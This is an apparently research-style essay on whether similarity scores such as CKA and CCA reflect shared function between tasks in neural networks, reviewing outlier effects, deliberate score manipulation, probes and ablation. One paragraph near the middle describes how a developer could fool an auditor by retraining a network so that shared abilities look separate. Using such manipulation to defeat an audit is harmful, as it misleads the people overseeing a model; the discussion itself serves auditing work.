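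The canonical ridge, a form of CCA with a penalty κ, varies the weighting more smoothly. It gives each component the weight λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the component's variance. With the normalisation that Kornblith and colleagues derive, the score equals mean squared CCA at κ = 0 for layers of equal size and approaches linear CKA as κ grows. In the ten-component example, the score is 0.10 at κ = 0, 0.30 at κ = 1, 0.92 at κ = 10 and 0.999 as κ tends to infinity. Kornblith and colleagues considered the method less useful for exploration because it requires choosing κ. Plotting the score over the whole range of κ avoids that choice and shows whether the conclusion depends on it.

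These adjustments don't determine whether the dominant component should count toward the score. To find out, we can remove its direction from the layer under both cues and measure accuracy on both tasks. If neither task loses accuracy, there is good reason to leave the component out of the score. If both lose accuracy, the component is part of their functional overlap, and leaving it out would make the score too low.

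## Can the score change while the network's behaviour stays the same?

A few pictures with extreme activations can create a dominant component, and those pictures then largely determine linear CKA. Researchers have also deliberately changed CKA by retraining a network while keeping its answers nearly constant.

### Moving some of the inputs

Davari and colleagues worked out what happens to linear CKA when some of the inputs move away from the rest. Take a centred activation matrix X and copy it. In the copy, leave a share ρ of the rows where they are, and shift all the other rows by a distance c in one direction v. As c grows without limit, linear CKA between X and the copy tends to

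[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (||m||² / mean ||x||²) × √PR(X).

Here m is the mean activation vector of the unshifted rows, and mean ||x||² is the average squared length of all the rows of X. PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of components.

The formula follows from the way CKA weights components by variance. When c is very large, nearly all of the copy's variance lies in one component, the pattern s that separates the shifted rows from the unshifted ones. Linear CKA between X and a single pattern s is ||X's||² / (||X'X|| ||s||²), and writing this in terms of the group's mean gives the limit above. The limit does not depend on v, the direction in which the rows are shifted.

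Swapping the two groups gives the same limit, because after centring it doesn't matter which group moved. For a single outlier among n pictures, we can therefore set ρ to 1/n, and the first factor becomes 1/(n − 1). With 10,000 pictures, a participation ratio of 20 and an outlier whose activation vector originally had average length, the limit is √20 / 9,999, or about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 pictures have the same activations in both matrices apart from a common offset.

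In this example, the outlier must move about 62 times the typical length of an activation vector before linear CKA falls to 0.5.

Moving a whole group of points lowers the score over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a similar cube beside it. They then moved the second cube in a random direction, keeping the arrangement of points within each cube the same. Linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2. For these cubes, the formula gives a limit of about 0.11, and the score should fall below 0.2 at a shift of about 11, which is less than the typical distance of 13 between two random points in the same cube.

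RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. The score did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median, but this is a weak argument for narrow kernels. With a kernel this narrow, two points at the median distance have a similarity of only 0.000004, so even two unrelated clouds of points would score close to 1, much as in the four-picture example. Davari and colleagues also describe this bandwidth as much less informative than wider ones.

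They also tested real activations from the last hidden layer of a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Using 10,000 training images, they fitted a linear classifier that separated the ten classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They then shifted the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving the activations of just one image also lowered CKA, but only at large distances.

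This shows that the same classifier could still extract the class information after the shift. The network's own next layer would be unaffected by the shift only if its weights were perpendicular to v.

A shift of this kind barely changes mean CCA. Combinations of units perpendicular to v keep their activations, so in a layer with p independent units, at least p − 1 of the canonical correlations stay at 1. SVCCA lacks this stability because its variance threshold can discard those combinations. Once the shift accounts for more than 99 percent of the copy's variance, the threshold keeps only the separating pattern.

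An outlier can raise or lower the CKA score between two tasks in one network. If one picture produces extreme activations under the letter cue only, the score can be near 0 even when the rest of the activity is identical. If it produces extreme activations under both cues, the score can be near 1 even when the rest is unrelated. The second case seems more likely, because both tasks run the same picture through the same weights.

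### A few pictures behind a block of similar layers

Researchers often display CKA as a map, a grid with one score for every pair of layers in a network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes large blocks of consecutive layers with very high CKA in the maps of very wide or deep networks after ordinary training. The blocks appeared where the first principal component held a large fraction of the variance. The paper adds that each layer inside a block still transforms its input nonlinearly, so the high scores did not mean that the layers did nothing.

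In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks to a small set of pictures. They measured how far each picture's activations lay along the first principal component. Most values were small, but some were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer network, the pictures with extreme values all had blue backgrounds, while in another that differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white image had much less effect.

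Leaving out the most extreme 10 percent of the pictures removed the block entirely in all three networks tested this way. In one of them, leaving out 1 percent was enough. The weights stayed the same, and only the pictures used for the comparison changed. Blocks also appeared with other kernels, though less strongly than with the linear one, and removing the same pictures eliminated them.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the blocks reflect a real property of the pictures that the network responds to. But the network may not need that response. When they penalised any first principal component that held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. It rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. They warn that such a penalty may change other things about the network, so this is weaker evidence than an ablation would be. They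 mainly studied networks that were large relative to their training sets.

These maps compare layers within one network, which is closer to our case than a comparison between networks. A blue background could push the score between two tasks close to 1, as brightness did in the ten-component example. A simple check is to remove the 1 percent of pictures with the longest activation vectors in either task and recompute the score, then do the same with the top 10 percent.

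### Training a network to produce a chosen score

Davari and colleagues went on to ask whether they could set the CKA map of a network to anything they liked. They started with a network that classified CIFAR-10 test pictures with 85.9 percent accuracy and retrained it to minimise

distillation loss + λ Σᵢⱼ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ).

The distillation loss penalises any departure from the original network's outputs. M is the current CKA map and T is the target map. The function ln cosh is close to half the squared difference when the difference is small, so the second term pulls every score in the map towards its target. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Davari and colleagues weakened the second term, by multiplying λ by 0.8, when accuracy on a separate set of pictures fell by more than a fixed tolerance, and otherwise strengthened it by dividing λ by 0.8.

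They tried three targets and repeated the experiment with a vision transformer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Target | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, RBF CKA | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
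| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4 | 84.3 | 85.2 |

Raising CKA reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Lowering it had a similarly small effect for linear CKA in the convolutional network, but reduced accuracy by 1.6 points for RBF CKA and by 3.5 points in the transformer. The table uses an RBF bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance. At 0.4 times the median, lowering the scores reduced accuracy to 81.7 percent. So it seems easier to make layers look alike than different while preserving accuracy.

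Davari and colleagues even used pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as target maps. The resulting maps closely resembled the pictures, while accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent.

Davari and colleagues took versions of a 34-layer ResNet that were two, four and five times the normal width, and trained them to reproduce the CKA map of the normal one. The blocks typical of wide networks disappeared from the maps, but accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points: from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at twice the normal width, from 93.7 to 94.1 at four times and from 93.7 to 93.2 at five times. The maps kept their new appearance when the researchers computed them on scans of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like the training pictures.

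To see how retraining had raised the scores, they plotted the last hidden layer of the network with high CKA between all layers. A group of pictures from a single class had moved far from the rest. The objective included no term for outliers, yet the optimisation produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes. If the same pictures are extreme in every layer, every layer has the same dominant component, which would explain the high scores.

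Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, because two networks with 85 percent accuracy can make different mistakes. The distillation loss makes this less likely, and the networks with altered linear CKA maps also performed about as well as the original on corrupted pictures, averaging between 65.5 and 66.0 percent compared with 66.0. A larger gap in the evidence is that retraining changed the weights, and Davari and colleagues did not ablate anything. The layers may have divided the computation differently after retraining, in which case some of the change in CKA would reflect a real functional difference.

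### Changing the score without changing any answer

We can change the score between two tasks in one network without changing their functional overlap. Suppose the object and letter tasks produce the same ten uncorrelated patterns on the same ten units, each with a variance of 1, so that linear CKA is 1. We then add a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0, so it cannot affect the output. The unit is inactive under the object cue, but under the letter cue it responds strongly to dark pictures, with a variance of 100 and no correlation with the ten patterns. Linear CKA falls to 0.03.

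An idle unit, like the unused brightness unit described earlier, can also raise the score. If the two tasks' ten patterns are unrelated, adding an idle unit that responds to dark pictures under both cues raises linear CKA from 0 to 0.999. In both cases, the network's answers and the effect of silencing any original unit stay exactly the same.

One idle unit barely changes the mean canonical correlation, which stays at 1 in the first case and rises from 0 to 0.09 in the second. But the mean gives each dimension equal weight, so many idle units can change it a lot. In the second case, adding 90 idle units that follow the same 90 new patterns in both tasks would raise it from 0 to 0.90.

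We don't even need an idle unit, because rescaling the existing ones is enough. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output 0 otherwise. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number a and divide its outgoing weights by a, the next layer receives the same input as before. In the four-picture example, with X = [2f, g] and Y = [f, h], let us do this to the first unit:

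| First unit multiplied by | Linear CKA | PWCCA weighted by X | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The two tasks depend on each unit to exactly the same degree in all three rows, yet linear CKA varies across almost its whole range. Mean CCA doesn't change, because the rescaling is an invertible linear map. Ignoring such maps wasn't justified when each task had a different one, since the next layer cannot undo both. Here both tasks undergo the same map, and the next layer undoes it. This favours CCA for this purpose, although CCA still gives full weight to small components that may be noise.

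Duplicating a unit has a similar effect. If we replace a unit with nine copies and divide the outgoing weights by nine, the next layer again receives the same input, but the unit's activation pattern now contributes nine times the variance. For linear CKA, this is the same as multiplying the unit's activation by 3. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to 0 between pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, and that duplication alone can cause this. Silencing one copy does have a different effect from silencing the original unit, though silencing all nine has the same effect.

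Changes that leave a network's function the same are a good test for any similarity measure, because the right answer is known in advance. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* uses this test, with rescaled and reordered units in networks that compute the same function.

*POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to check whether a network has forgotten a class, shows that stretching each unit by a slightly different amount leaves CKA between the original and stretched activations just below 1. A score between two tasks that starts well below 1 can change more. If we stretch the first unit in the example by 10 percent, linear CKA between X and its stretched copy is 0.999, but CKA between the two tasks rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

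Computing the score from XW and YW, where W holds the weights into the next layer, partly solves this problem. These products leave out idle units and any shift that the next layer ignores, and they don't change when units in the layer are rescaled or duplicated. But rescaling the next layer's units changes W, so the same problem arises one layer later.

### How much freedom a task leaves the hidden layer

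*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how far a task determines the activity inside a network in a simple case, networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function. Such a network multiplies its input by W₁ to get the hidden activations and multiplies these by W₂ to get the output. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁, so any invertible linear map can be applied to the hidden activations without changing the output if W₂ is changed to undo it. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, provided that W₂ gives them zero weight or cancels them out.

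Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that perform a task with the lowest possible error. Without further restrictions on the weights, the Gram matrix of the hidden layer can take almost any form. In one example, a network learned where each item belongs in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still performed the task with the lowest possible error. They call such representations task-agnostic.

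The freedom disappears if the network's weights must also be as small as possible. Every solution then has the same Gram matrix, which the training data determine completely. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. Solutions that keep the readout weights and hidden activations as small as possible also share a single Gram matrix, but it is usually a different one.

They then varied the weights at random among solutions with equal error and compared networks by RSA, which here means correlating their Gram matrices. For task-agnostic networks, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. For task-specific networks, it stayed constant. When the two networks were of different types, the correlation was below 1 even if they computed the same function. Linear CKA starts from the same Gram matrices, so it has the same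 problem.

Robustness to noise in its weights pushes a network towards a task-specific representation. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions least affected by such noise are those with the smallest readout weights and hidden activations. Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to do well on new data has this effect, so we can't tell from good generalisation which kind of representation a two-layer linear network has.

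The theory covers comparisons between networks. A purely linear network cannot perform two tasks on cue, because the cue would only add a constant to its output. However, Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. In separate tests, rescaling units, duplicating them or including idle ones did not change the error on new images. When they added noise to the weights, the error rose faster than in the original network, though duplication caused the smallest increase.

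### Irrelevant activity and real differences in mechanism

The bound from *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* showed that strong noise in the activations also lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations. With enough extra dimensions, the noise makes each input's representation similar only to itself, so the noisy Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

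The paper examines this because the researchers wanted to train recurrent networks that solve familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. Each new network had to perform the task while its activity stayed dissimilar to that of an earlier network. If they had measured similarity with CKA, a new network could have lowered the score by adding irrelevant activity while keeping the old solution. They instead penalised how well the new network's activity predicted the old network's by linear regression, because adding irrelevant activity cannot make that prediction worse. They note that CCA would also have prevented the problem.

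The networks trained this way found different solutions. In one task, a network had to keep a running total of whichever of two inputs a cue indicated. Ordinary networks held the total in a line of stable or nearly stable states, whereas the new ones used oscillations. Ordinary networks usually performed somewhat better under the training conditions, but a new network sometimes did better under harder ones, such as a memory task with heavy noise and a long delay.

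Two networks that behave alike can get a low score because of irrelevant activity, or because they have different mechanisms that give similar answers on the usual inputs. In the second case, the low score is not an error. Likewise, a low CKA between two tasks in one network could come from a unit that neither task uses or from separate mechanisms. Ablation can distinguish these cases, because silencing an unused unit affects neither task.

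### When the training is unknown

Davari and colleagues do not reject linear CKA. They say some of the transformations they describe may never arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together, including the orthogonal Procrustes distance. Braun and colleagues give this view some support by pointing to research suggesting that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Many researchers also penalise large weights directly. Such a penalty favours balanced incoming and outgoing weights, so a network trained with it would be unlikely to have one unit arbitrarily scaled up by a factor of three.

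I would not rely too heavily on this for two tasks, because the balanced scale depends on the size of the weights, not on how much the tasks share.

Ordinary training also made blue or white backgrounds dominate the networks of Nguyen and colleagues, with the colour depending on the random seed.

Davari and colleagues urge the most caution when a model's training procedure is unknown, inconsistent or uncontrolled, as it can be for openly released pretrained models. A researcher who trains a network can at least rule out a term in the objective that targets CKA, and can retrain with other seeds to see whether the score between two tasks holds, but someone who downloads a trained network usually can't do either.

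A developer could mislead an auditor by making two abilities look separate when they share machinery. Davari and colleagues manipulated scores between layers, not between tasks, but the idle unit shows that scores between tasks can also be manipulated without any loss of accuracy. An auditor could detect an idle unit by looking for strongly active units with negligible outgoing weights, and could detect cruder manipulations by plotting the activations and looking for a group of pictures far from the rest. Retraining the network might spread the change across many units, where neither check would find it. A low score from a network retrained this way is therefore poor evidence that removing one ability would leave the other intact, and the auditor would have to remove one and test both.

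## Do the scores predict probe accuracy, behaviour and the effects of ablation?

Constructed cases show that a score can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks. To find out, researchers have compared the scores with measures of function: linear probe accuracy, a network's answers, and performance loss after ablation. Nearly all of these studies compare separate networks, different layers or altered copies of one layer, so their results only partly apply to two tasks in one network.

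### Ranking distances against functional differences

Ding and colleagues set out the usual design. They collect many activation matrices for the same inputs and choose a functional measure f that gives each matrix a number, such as probe accuracy. They take the matrix with the highest accuracy as the reference, A. For every other matrix B, they compute a distance d(A, B), such as 1 minus the CKA, and the functional difference |f(A) − f(B)|. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if matrices further from A always differ more from it in function, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

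The best matrix is the reference because two poor ones can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. Two networks that are both 60 percent accurate but make different mistakes have a functional difference of 0, although a good distance measure should give a large value for them.

The first collection contained all 12 layers of ten BERT networks with different random seeds. Probes trained on these layers classified sentiment and judged whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The second contained copies of BERT layers with up to 767 of the 768 principal components deleted. The third contained 100 networks that started from one pretrained BERT and were fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The functional measure was the whole network's accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The fourth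 contained 100 smaller BERT networks that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and the measure was accuracy on two stress tests, one with antonyms and one with numbers.

| What varied | Functional measure | Linear CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Probe, QNLI | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Layer and seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Deleted components and seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
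| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The high correlations in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Probe accuracy depended strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so a distance that only counted the layers between A and B would probably have done well too. In the third row, CKA does worse because it barely changes when small components are lost.

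The 100 networks performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary pairs only, yet these still predicted some of the variation on HANS. When they resampled the data to check the differences between measures, PWCCA predicted this variation better than Procrustes, and Procrustes better than CKA, at most layers. But even a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in rank unexplained.

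None of the measures did well on the stress tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that the networks may have varied too little in accuracy, or that two sources of random variation are harder to account for than one. The measures also did poorly on image networks, where the average correlation across 100 ResNets and 19 types of image corruption was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes. PWCCA is missing from the image results because the layers had more dimensions than there were inputs.

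The difference in accuracy, |f(A) − f(B)|, doesn't measure functional overlap between two tasks in one network. A network might name objects and letters with 90 percent accuracy each, using either entirely separate units or all the same units for the two tasks. The difference would be 0 in both cases. The ranking design is still useful, but only if a measure of shared dependence replaces the difference in accuracy.

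### Individual answers and learned shortcuts

Networks with the same accuracy can give different individual answers, so Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared individual answers as well as accuracy in their *ReSi* benchmark. The benchmark covers 24 similarity measures and 14 kinds of network, and nearly all of it uses the last hidden layer.

Two of the six tests correlate the similarity score for a pair of networks with how closely the pair agree in accuracy or in the probabilities they assign to each answer. The networks in these tests differ only in their training seeds. Three other tests use groups of five networks. The groups differ in how many training labels the researchers randomised, how much they altered the training inputs ("augmentation"), or how reliably an artificial shortcut in the input indicated the correct label. A good score should be higher within a group than between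 groups. The last test checks whether nearby layers of one network score higher than distant ones.

The table gives results for BERT on sentiment and for an 18-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes. Higher is better in every row. The rows for accuracy, answers and layer order contain rank correlations, and the other rows contain the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the score separates the groups perfectly.

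| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: SVCCA | BERT: PWCCA | ResNet: CKA | ResNet: SVCCA | ResNet: PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Individual answers | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Randomised labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
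| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In *ReSi*, PWCCA has negative correlations for BERT, so pairs with higher PWCCA similarity tended to give *less* similar answers. Yet PWCCA was the best predictor of accuracy on HANS in the study by Ding and colleagues, which also used BERT networks with different fine-tuning seeds. Ding and colleagues averaged over all 12 layers and compared every network with a single reference, while *ReSi* uses one layer and all pairs. The sample is also small. Ten networks give 45 pairs, and each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network can shift the correlation.

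The shortcut test addresses functional overlap most directly because it concerns which features a network relies on. CKA separated the ResNet groups perfectly, but for BERT it reached only 0.38, where random ordering would give about 0.29 with three groups and 0.17 with five. The choice of layer may partly explain the ResNet result. The test inputs contained shortcuts that no longer matched the labels, so networks that relied on them must have answered differently. A middle layer would be a harder test because the last hidden layer is only one step away from the answer.

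Across all the tests, CKA ranked 1st of the 24 measures for language, 8th for vision and 11th for graph networks. SVCCA ranked 8th, 22nd and 19th, and PWCCA 17th, 16th and 22nd. Other comparisons depend just as much on the benchmark. In a test mentioned in the earlier survey by Klabunde and colleagues, RTD, a measure based on topology, tracked functional similarity better than CKA. But in all three examples that *ReSi* presents in detail, CKA predicted individual answers better than RTD.

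### Agreement between decoders and agreement between networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, report some of the most favourable results for CKA. They compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, some with altered ImageNet pictures and others with new tasks, such as recognising faces or flowers. For each set, they correlated the similarity scores between models with how alike the models' answers were. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.22 for mean CCA.

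But those answers came from linear classifiers that Bo and colleagues trained on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output. The 0.66 therefore measures how well CKA predicts agreement between those classifiers, which doesn't involve the models' own later computation. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the result assumes a particular kind of readout, and that a sparse one, which uses only a few units, could change the ranking of the measures.

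The collection also included untrained models. Procrustes separated these from trained ones by an average of 3.73 on a scale based on standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for CCA. All the behavioural measures also separated the two groups. Some of the correlation with behaviour must therefore come from the difference between trained and untrained models, which doesn't arise when comparing two tasks in one trained network. CCA may also have done worse because some of the sets contained too few images.

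The relation was weaker for the networks' own predictions. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers of several sizes on an artificial language with a hierarchical structure and tested how they generalised to new kinds of sentence. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the result depended on which representation the researchers compared.

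Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, trained image networks and game-playing agents and likewise found no strict relation between CKA and the similarity of their outputs. Three networks trained on CIFAR-100 had pairwise CKA scores of 0.49 to 0.50 on small ImageNet images, while three untrained networks scored 0.71 to 0.80.

Yellapragada also built pairs of networks with high CKA and very different outputs. In a simple case, two networks have the same last hidden layer, but one has the other's output weights multiplied by −1. CKA at that layer is 1, but every preference between two answers is reversed. Two tasks in one network can't differ in this way because they share the output weights, though a constant offset from the cue can still lead them to different answers.

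### Ablation as the measure of function

Hayne and colleagues used ablation in convolutional image networks to find out what the rest of the network depends on. Layers in these networks can have far more units than the BERT layers in the earlier benchmark, and plain CCA is often uninformative in layers that large. They therefore tested regularised versions of CCA, which add a penalty as the canonical ridge does. They also tested CKA and Procrustes.

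One study ablated groups of units thought to carry information, then tested how closely each similarity measure tracked the resulting changes in the network's performance and in linear decodability.

Every measure was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than the regularised CCA methods, but their advantage was smaller when performance was the criterion. The ranking of CKA above CCA in many probe studies is therefore less reliable for judging what information the network uses.

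The two criteria can give different results for X = [2f, g], the object task's matrix in the four-picture example, if the next layer takes input only from the second unit.

| Unit silenced | CKA between X and the altered copy | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| First (2f) | 0.24 | None |
| Second (g) | 0.97 | Complete loss |

CKA shows a large change when we silence the unit the network doesn't need, and almost no change when we silence the unit it depends on entirely. Mean CCA, the sum of canonical correlations divided by the number of units in the layer, is 0.50 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. In a layer of 100 independently varying units, silencing any one of them gives 0.99, whether or not the network needs it.

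These are extreme cases, since real layers usually read from many units. The finding of Hayne and colleagues is about relative sensitivity, so their measures may still have followed performance to some degree. Their experiment also compares an intact representation with a damaged copy, so it doesn't test whether the same ablations harm two tasks with a high similarity score. It does remove one common argument for expecting this, which is that the scores predict probe accuracy and therefore predict function.

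Selecting units by their responses has a similar problem. Lado (2025) ranked units by how selectively they respond to faces, using many different methods, and found that these rankings agreed poorly with one based on silencing the units. Yet units chosen by any of the methods gave similar accuracy when used to decode faces. In another vision network, by contrast, face-selective activity had a correlation of −0.61 with the effect of silencing. Selectivity seems to predict the effect of silencing well in some networks and poorly in others.

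### Why the scores follow decodable information

The proof by Harvey and colleagues that CKA and CCA measure agreement between linear readouts offers an explanation. For a target z over M pictures, they choose the readout weights w that maximise

z'Xw / M − w'Gw / 2.

The first term rewards a readout Xw that matches the target. The second penalises large weights or large outputs, depending on the choice of the matrix G. The best readout turns out to be K_X z, where

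K_X = XG⁻¹X' / M.

The same steps for Y give K_Y z, and the dot product of the two readouts is z'K_X K_Y z. If the target's values for different pictures are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average dot product over targets is tr(K_X K_Y).

When G is a multiple of the identity matrix, K_X is proportional to the Gram matrix XX', and normalising the average gives linear CKA. When G is the covariance matrix of X, the result is mean squared CCA. The derivation doesn't use the weights into the network's next layer. Its readouts are newly fitted to the activations, and the network may contain nothing like them.

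Harvey and colleagues justify decoding as a stand-in for function by noting that later layers can readily access whatever is linearly decodable, but those layers may not use all of it. In the example above, f is the easiest pattern to read from X, and the next layer does not use it. The scores and the probes are sensitive to the loss of f for the same reason, so it makes sense that they agree better with each other than with performance.

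Silencing a unit that has the same activation for every picture doesn't change the scores, because they are centred, or what a new probe can decode, because the probe can adjust its intercept. But the network's next layer keeps its old intercepts, so performance can collapse even though no decodable information is lost.

The average over random targets can also mislead. In the four-picture example, the CKA of 0.69 comes entirely from f. If both tasks need only f, that value understates what they share. If the object task needs g and the letter task needs h, the value reflects a pattern that neither task needs. Harvey and colleagues show that the agreement for the best and worst possible targets equals the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)/2. Choosing targets that matter to the two tasks would make the score more relevant, but the score would still measure what a new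 decoder can extract.

The same theory may explain why Procrustes and CKA often perform alike. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts from two representations are close on average. The reverse holds only when the representations have few effective dimensions.

Knowing what can be decoded from a network, even perfectly, does not tell us which units carry the information. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares two kinds of network that recognise handwritten digits. In one kind, units respond in a graded way to several digits. In the other, training favours clusters of units that respond sharply to a single digit. When the researchers compared each kind with ordinary networks, CKA averaged 0.976 for both, so it did not detect the difference in organisation. If each digit counts as a task, that difference should change functional overlap, because silencing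 one unit would presumably affect several tasks in the first kind of network and mainly one in the second. However, the study measured only the units' responses, not the effects of silencing them.

Prince et al. (2024), in *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, propose that researchers comparing networks with brains state explicitly how they think a later stage reads the information, then test that account by perturbing the system. The proposal suits artificial networks especially well, because researchers know the readout weights and can silence any unit.

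### Connecting two networks

Model stitching seems like a more functional alternative because it tests whether one network can use another's activity. Researchers train a small layer to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. If the combined network performs well, they often conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that this conclusion can be wrong. They successfully stitched together image networks with very different biases. They also successfully stitched models trained for entirely different tasks on different kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into networks that recognise handwritten digits or ImageNet pictures.

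Geometry makes the noise result less surprising. Suppose there are ten classes and the noise forms one cluster for each. If the ten cluster centres are in general position, a linear layer with an intercept can map them to any ten points, including points that the late layers assign to the ten classes. The noise then carries no information about the picture except its class label. A successful stitch therefore shows that the late layers can get an answer from the activity, but not that both networks compute the answer in the same way.

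For two tasks in one network, a trained connecting layer would also erase the difference between units. It could move a pattern from units 1 and 2 to units 3 and 4, so the constructed case in which two tasks carry one pattern on separate units would count as a perfect match. Without the trained layer, the method still fails. If the cue enters only at the first layer, everything above a middle layer depends only on that layer's activations, so copying the object task's activations into the letter task would produce the name of the object, however much the tasks share.

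### A direct test for tasks in one network

In the missing experiment, one would take a network that performs many tasks, silence each unit in turn and record how much accuracy every task loses. Each task then has a loss profile, with one number per unit. The correlation between two tasks' loss profiles is their *ablation overlap*. Suppose a third cue tells our example network to name the background colour, and the losses in percentage points are as follows.

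| Unit silenced | Object task | Letter task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 19 |

The ablation overlap is 0.91 for objects and letters, −0.94 for objects and colours, and −0.98 for letters and colours. A score that tracks functional overlap should be much higher for objects and letters than for the other two pairs. A rank correlation between score and ablation overlap across all 190 pairs of 20 tasks would show how well the score predicts shared dependence.

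No published study seems to have compared CKA, SVCCA or PWCCA scores with ablation overlap across pairs of tasks. The 20-task networks of Yang, Joglekar and colleagues would be suitable for this. Saha and colleagues measured double dissociations in multitask networks, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* compared directions that it had selected by intervention, but none of these three studies made the comparison.

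Plain correlation fails when both tasks depend equally on every unit. If ablating any unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on both tasks, the tasks overlap completely, but their profiles have no variation to correlate. The cosine between the uncentred profiles is 1 in this case, so both measures are worth reporting. Accuracy is also a coarse measure for single units, because many of them change few answers when ablated. The rise in the network's training loss, measured on new pictures, would register smaller effects.

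Noise in the loss profiles lowers the apparent overlap. Measuring each profile twice, on separate sets of pictures, gives an estimate of this noise. If the two measurements of each profile correlate at 0.5, a true overlap of 0.8 will appear as about 0.4. The object and letter profiles should also come from different pictures, because a few pictures that happen to be fragile under both cues could make the overlap look too high.

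Single-unit ablations can miss a task's dependence on redundant units. Silencing several hundred random groups, each with a tenth of the units, catches some of this dependence and gives a profile with one entry per group. To test directions, we would remove each of a fixed set, such as the principal components of the activity pooled across tasks, under both cues. The results for units and directions may well disagree, as in the layer that stores *a + b* and *a − b*, and a score might predict one and not the other.

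The effect of ablation also depends on what replaces the unit's activity. Setting a unit to its average within each task removes only its variation over pictures, which is the part that the centred scores can measure. Setting it to zero also removes the constant offset from the cue. Running both versions would show whether a score fails to predict the effect of ablation because it measures the variation poorly or because it leaves out the offset.

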